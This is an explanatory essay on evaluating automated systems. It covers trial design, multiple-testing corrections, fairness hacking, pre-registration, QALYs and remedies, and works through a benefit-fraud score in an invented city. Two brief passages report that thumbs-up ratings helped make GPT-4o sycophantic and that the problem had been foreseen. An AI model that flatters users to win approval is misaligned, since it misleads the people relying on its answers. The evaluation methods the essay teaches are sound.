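Companies often compare heavy users of a product with light users, who may differ in many other ways. Barshay describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor that an Arizona district offered to 6,000 pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Motivated pupils might have done better anyway, and the funder hopes to run a randomised trial to find out.

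Suppose the invented city builds a chatbot to help people complete new benefit claims and shows it to a random half of 4,000 applicants.

| Invented figures | Applicants | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Offered the chatbot and used it | 1,200 | 900 (75%) |
| Offered it and did not use it | 800 | 400 (50%) |
| All who were offered it | 2,000 | 1,300 (65%) |
| Not offered it | 2,000 | 1,280 (64%) |

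People who used the chatbot had a success rate 25 percentage points higher than people who ignored it, but offering it raised the rate by only one point, with a confidence interval from about −2 to +4. Most of the 25-point gap came from existing differences between those who chose to use it and those who didn't. Randomising does not remove all selection bias, because the people who rely most on a tool may refuse to join a trial that could take it away.

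The city could run this trial without reading any conversations, because the benefit office would only need to count correct claims in each group. This matters because people tell assistants things they would not put on a benefits form, and deleting names gives limited protection to someone who has described a rare illness and their workplace. In Sierra Leone, Google recorded all 7,421 conversations, obtained consent from parents and pupils, and used software to remove personal details before analysis.

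If the chatbot lowered the success rate, counts alone would not show why, and someone would have to read conversations to find the faulty advice. The city could ask a random sample of users for permission to read theirs, but those who refuse may have had the most sensitive problems.

### Clicks or stated preferences

Operators can argue that engagement reflects users' preferences more accurately than surveys do. People give up time to read a post but nothing to answer a survey, where they may claim worthier tastes than they have. The Twitter audit gives this argument some support, since users slightly preferred the engagement-ranked posts overall. The argument is much less convincing for political posts, where people kept responding to material they said they did not want.

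But asking people is not always safer. A thumbs-up is also a stated preference, and thumbs-up ratings helped produce the sycophantic GPT-4o. Considered answers can be wrong too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test than the control group's 56.3 per cent but did not rate their own knowledge any higher, so a survey would have missed the gain.

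Stated preferences deserve more weight than clicks when people have had time to reflect and are the best judges of the question, such as whether they want more politics in their feed. They are a poor guide to whether someone has learned algebra or received sound advice, which a test or a later outcome can show. Users' preferences are also not enough when satisfying them would harm someone else. A reader may sincerely want posts that insult the opposing political party, so a reviewer of that feed should also ask the people being insulted.

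## Reach a verdict when outcomes conflict

A feed that pleases its readers by showing them posts that insult their opponents helps one group and harms another, and measurement alone cannot settle which matters more. The same problem arises with the hypothetical benefit-fraud score, which leads the city to find 220 more overpayments a year but also to wrongly suspend benefits for 76 more households. Before anyone weighs such figures, the reviewer should check that a bad result isn't just due to chance, which is more likely to produce one when an audit measures many outcomes.

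### How a long search produces a false alarm

If an auditor tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 per cent level, and the system affects none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. That figure includes both false harms and false benefits. The chance of at least one false harm is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or 40 per cent, and an operator looking for good news has the same chance of finding a false benefit.

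The FDA's guidance for drug companies, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), puts the chance of at least one false benefit at about 22 per cent for ten independent outcomes. Related outcomes, such as arrears and evictions, add less risk than independent ones. Splitting the data adds risk because it increases the number of tests. An auditor who checks four outcomes in each of five districts runs 20 tests.

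*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two ways to manipulate a fairness assessment. An analyst can apply one fairness measure to many groups, or many measures to the same groups, and report only the convenient results. Either method can make a fair system look unfair or an unfair one look fair.

Meding and Hagendorff illustrate the problem of choosing a measure with a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a score used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a medium or high score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards. Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either side of fairness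 hacking.

Statistical correction would not have settled that dispute, because neither finding was due to chance. An auditor has to choose the measure beforehand and justify it by how each kind of error affects people. *Fair Enough* (2021) makes the choice easier by showing that dozens of fairness measures fall into a handful of clusters, so an auditor can test one measure from each.

### Fix the outcomes, then publish whatever happens

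The simplest protection is to publish the list of outcomes and the analysis plan before seeing the data. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that readers can then distinguish a prediction from an explanation devised afterwards, though it acknowledges that registration can make projects longer and more stressful. Plans may still change, and in *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues ask evaluators to document and justify each departure. The FDA is stricter and says that nobody should change the analysis plan after learning which patients received the drug. A reviewer can copy this by asking a colleague to hold the outcome data until the plan is public.

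The plan should name one or two primary outcomes, on which the main conclusion will rest. In the invented city, wrongful suspensions and waiting times for new claims are good candidates because both are common enough to measure fairly precisely. Evictions matter more than either but are too rare, so they can be a planned secondary outcome. The FDA treats rare deaths in drug trials the same way. Evictions would be secondary only because the study may not detect a change in them, so a clear rise could still decide the verdict.

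If a bad result on any one of several outcomes would be enough to fail the system, the auditor should correct for the number of tests, n. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by n, so with 20 tests a threshold of 5 per cent becomes 0.25 per cent. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/n, the next with 0.05/(n − 1) and so on, stopping at the first failure. If four outcomes have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, while the first two are significant under Holm.

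Correcting for multiple tests makes real harms harder to detect. A study with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a given harm in a single test has a 62 per cent chance after a Bonferroni correction for four tests, and 41 per cent after a correction for 20. An operator could therefore weaken an audit by asking the auditors to test more outcomes. This is another reason to keep the main list short and to report uncorrected estimates alongside corrected ones. The rise from 64 to 140 wrongful suspensions is more than five standard errors if suspensions are independent, so it would remain statistically significant after correction for thousands of tests.

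Null results need publishing too, because a reader who sees only the alarming or flattering audits cannot tell how many others found nothing. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, has a useful rule that every confirmatory audit uses up part of a fixed allowance for error once it starts, even if nobody finishes it. A supplier planning five audits could split a 5 per cent allowance into 1 per cent for each, and would then gain much less by publishing only the most favourable one.

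Publication also lets others check a result, which rarely happens with AI benchmarks. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 reported results and found that 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold about half the time.

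### Separate the evidence from its value

Health technology assessment has two stages. Assessors first estimate what a treatment does and how certain those estimates are. A committee then decides whether the effects justify using it, which is called appraisal. The law governing Europe's joint assessments, European Union (2021), bars the reports from including value judgements or conclusions about overall benefit, and leaves those to each member state. The manufacturer can point out factual errors in a draft but cannot comment on the results.

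The split lets people who disagree about values use the same evidence. It also makes it harder for an assessor who favours a verdict to adjust the estimates to fit it. The UK liver review shows why the second stage is necessary, since survival figures could not settle whether need, utility or benefit should come first. As NICE's *Interpreting the evidence and writing the guideline* puts it, "evidence alone cannot determine the content of a recommendation".

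Estimating effects can never be fully separated from judging how much they matter, because choosing which outcomes to estimate already involves values. In the invented city, claimants and professionals chose the outcomes, the reviewer should estimate the effects, and the elected council should decide how much those effects matter.

### Four ways to combine outcomes

A dashboard lists every outcome separately with its uncertainty, but it leaves officials free to emphasise whichever figure they like. It works best when there are few outcomes and the decision-maker must give written reasons.

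Minimum thresholds prevent a gain on one outcome from excusing serious harm on another. The council might rule out any system that wrongly suspends more than 80 households a year, however much money it recovers. If a system has to pass every threshold, the auditor need not correct for false passes, because one lucky result is not enough for approval. But safe systems will fail more often. One with an 80 per cent chance of passing each of four independent tests has only a 41 per cent chance of passing them all. A threshold also passes a system with 80 wrongful suspensions and fails one with 81, although the harm is nearly the same.

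Explicit weights combine the outcomes into a single score. *A role for MCDA to navigate the trade-offs* argues that NICE's committees already balance several criteria, and that stating the weights could make public health decisions more transparent. But a total can hide changes in its parts. In the invented loan trial, the number of households that fell into arrears or lost their home dropped from 412 to 344, while evictions rose from 252 to 304. The FDA warns about the same problem in drug trials and wants companies to report each component.

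Health assessors also have a common unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in worse health counts as less, so two years at a quality of 0.7 make 1.4 QALYs. NICE prefers to measure quality with a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression. It converts the answers into a score using the general public's judgements of how bad each state of health is.

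Spending on one treatment leaves less for others, so NICE also calculates what a treatment does for the health of the whole population:

Net health benefit = QALYs gained − extra cost / value placed on a QALY

In 2026, after a government decision, NICE raised its usual range to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. A hypothetical treatment that adds 0.3 QALYs for £9,000 would have a net benefit of −0.06 QALYs at the lower value and +0.04 at the higher one. NICE treats the range as a guide because it does not know exactly which services new spending displaces. It can give extra weight to some health gains, but it presents the results with and without that weight so that anyone can see how much health other patients give up.

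QALYs are a poor fit for a benefits office. If six weeks without money lowered someone's quality of life by 0.2, the loss would be 0.023 QALYs, or about £700 at £30,000 per QALY. That figure leaves out the person's debts and the unfairness of the suspension.

### The invented city's break-even point

The council can decide without putting an exact price on a wrongful suspension if it knows what price would change its decision. Suppose each overpayment found is worth 1,500 euros to the city and each investigation costs 300. Compared with the old system, the new one finds 220 more overpayments, worth 330,000 euros, and carries out 600 more investigations, which cost 180,000. That is a gain of 150,000 euros, or about 1,974 for each of the 76 extra wrongful suspensions. If the harm from a wrongful suspension is valued at more than that, the new system is worse than the old one.

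That comparison counts a gain from better ranking as a benefit of the extra investigations. If the city used the score for only 400 investigations, it would find 120 overpayments and wrongly suspend 56 people, finding more overpayments than the caseworkers with fewer wrongful suspensions at the same cost. The city then has to decide whether to carry out the other 600. Those would add 180 findings worth 270,000 euros, but would cost 180,000 euros and wrongly suspend 84 people, so the break-even falls to 1,071 euros per wrongful suspension. It is probably lower still, because the 400 highest-scoring cases should have a better hit rate than the next 600.

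Suppose also that 5 per cent of the people the city clears stop claiming although they are eligible, and that each loses 4,000 euros in benefits over the following year. That would be 35 people now, compared with 16 under the caseworkers and 14 if the city investigated only the 400 highest scores. If the council counts overpayments as money in the wrong hands, it should count unpaid entitlements the same way, not as savings.

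| Present system compared with | Gain | Break-even per wrongful suspension | Gain after lost entitlements | New break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 claims chosen by caseworkers | €150,000 | €1,974 | €74,000 | €974 |
| 400 claims with the highest scores | €90,000 | €1,071 | €6,000 | €71 |

Evictions give a rough idea of what a suspension costs. Of the 126 wrongly suspended households the reviewer traced, nine had lost their home. If each eviction costs the housing department 20,000 euros and the suspensions caused all nine, the average is 1,429 euros per suspension. If they caused only half, it is 714 euros. Both figures are far above 71 euros, so the extra 600 investigations do not seem worthwhile. The comparison with the old system is closer, since 974 euros lies between the two estimates.

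The result depends heavily on the 5 per cent figure, which is invented. If nobody eligible gave up, the break-even for the extra investigations would return to 1,071 euros, and they might be worthwhile. Before it debates the price of a suspension, the city should contact a random sample of people whose claims lapsed to estimate how many eligible people gave up.

The sums also omit some benefits. Investigations may deter fraud, and finding a mistake early leaves the claimant with a smaller debt. If the city hired nobody for the extra work, the 180,000 euros represents staff time taken from new claims. The longer waits result from that same loss of staff time, so the reviewer should not count both. The gain is spread thinly over all taxpayers while the harm falls on a few poor households, so the council may reasonably demand more than break-even.

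### When designers' defences succeed

Designers often reply that the outcome was outside their remit. This is a good defence if someone else controlled the outcome and the designers passed on any risks they knew about. The supplier of the fraud score built a ranking, and city managers decided to investigate more claims and suspend payments early. The fraud unit can say that evictions are the housing department's business, but it imposed the suspensions. The council can't use this defence because it runs both departments.

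Another reply is that the previous practice was worse. This defence succeeds if the old practice would really replace the system and the comparison covers the omitted outcomes as well as the official ones. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to establish what would happen without automation. The defence would be strong if the council had already committed to 1,000 investigations, because caseworkers would do worse at that volume. It fails if a better option is available at a reasonable cost, such as using the same score for fewer investigations.

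Designers may also object that it is unfair to judge them in hindsight. They are right if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm from what was known at launch. Reviewers who know the result will find this hard to judge, because harms tend to look obvious afterwards. They can check by giving the original design papers to people who don't know how the system turned out and asking them what might go wrong. Designers can no longer use this defence once they have received a credible warning. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, so the company could claim to be surprised by how bad the problem was, but not by its existence.

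All three defences are mainly about blame. Even if a designer did nothing wrong, the city may still have to change the system, because a household that goes six weeks without money suffers the same harm whether or not anyone could have foreseen it.

### Keep, change, restrict or withdraw

The reviewer should match the remedy to the part of the decision system that causes the harm.

| Decision | Findings that support it | Example from the invented city |
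|---|---|---|
| Keep | Results at least match the best realistic alternative, and the confidence intervals rule out unacceptable harm | Suspensions, drop-outs and waiting times stay within limits the council set beforehand |
| Change the target | People with equal scores differ in the construct | Fraud is four times as common among people with steady earnings as among those with irregular earnings and similar scores |
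| Change the action | The ranking is useful, but what staff do with it causes the harm | Staff stop payments before finishing the investigation |
| Restrict | Benefits exceed harms only for some people or up to some volume | The last 600 investigations add little |
| Withdraw | No workable change makes the system better than its replacement, or its safety is in serious doubt | Drop-outs and evictions stay high after every repair |

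Changing the action that the system triggers is often the cheapest fix. Suppose the invented city also suspends payments to 100 of the 300 people it finds to have been overpaid. If it kept paying everyone until their investigation ended, it would lose 400 euros on each of those 100 people, or 40,000 euros a year. It would also prevent all 140 wrongful suspensions, at about 286 euros each, which retraining the model would not have done.

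Restricting who a system applies to requires separate evidence. NICE excludes a group of patients from a treatment only if clear evidence shows that the treatment works differently, or is worse value, for that group. A city should be equally wary of exempting a district because the district did badly in one of twenty comparisons.

When the evidence is too weak for a firm verdict, NICE can allow a technology's use while researchers collect more evidence, or restrict the technology to research. It considers how likely a wrong decision is and who would suffer from it. It accepts more uncertainty where evidence is hard to produce, as with rare diseases, but is more cautious if the developer could have done better studies. An operator who could have counted suspensions and chose not to should likewise get less benefit of the doubt.

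Withdrawal does not require proof of harm. NICE withdraws its guidance if a technology's safety becomes uncertain, and may do so if a company breaks its promise to collect data. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns to have an algorithm abandoned. Organisations abandoned 24 of the algorithms, but the cases were chosen partly for their documentation, so this is not a typical success rate. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut disabled people's hours of home care, and nobody in the state could tell one recipient why. The state dropped the algorithm three years later, after a court ruled against it.

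Johnson and colleagues distinguish cases for withdrawing a system from cases for repairing it, because some critics object to automating the decision at all. Giving the system a better target would not satisfy someone who thinks a person should assess their care. The council or a court should decide whether that objection prevails, because it is a question of values. Withdrawal also requires a tested replacement, and Ragnedda and Ruiu want contracts to specify whether a public body can shut a system down without losing essential data.

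On these figures, the invented city has a case for keeping the score but using it differently. It should continue payments during each investigation and return to about 400 investigations a year until it knows how many eligible people give up. If the council wants to find fraud rather than honest mistakes, it should also retrain the model on cases that independent reviewers have confirmed as deliberate. A council that values deterrence highly might keep more of the investigations, but it should say so publicly and set a limit on how many people it is prepared to suspend wrongly.
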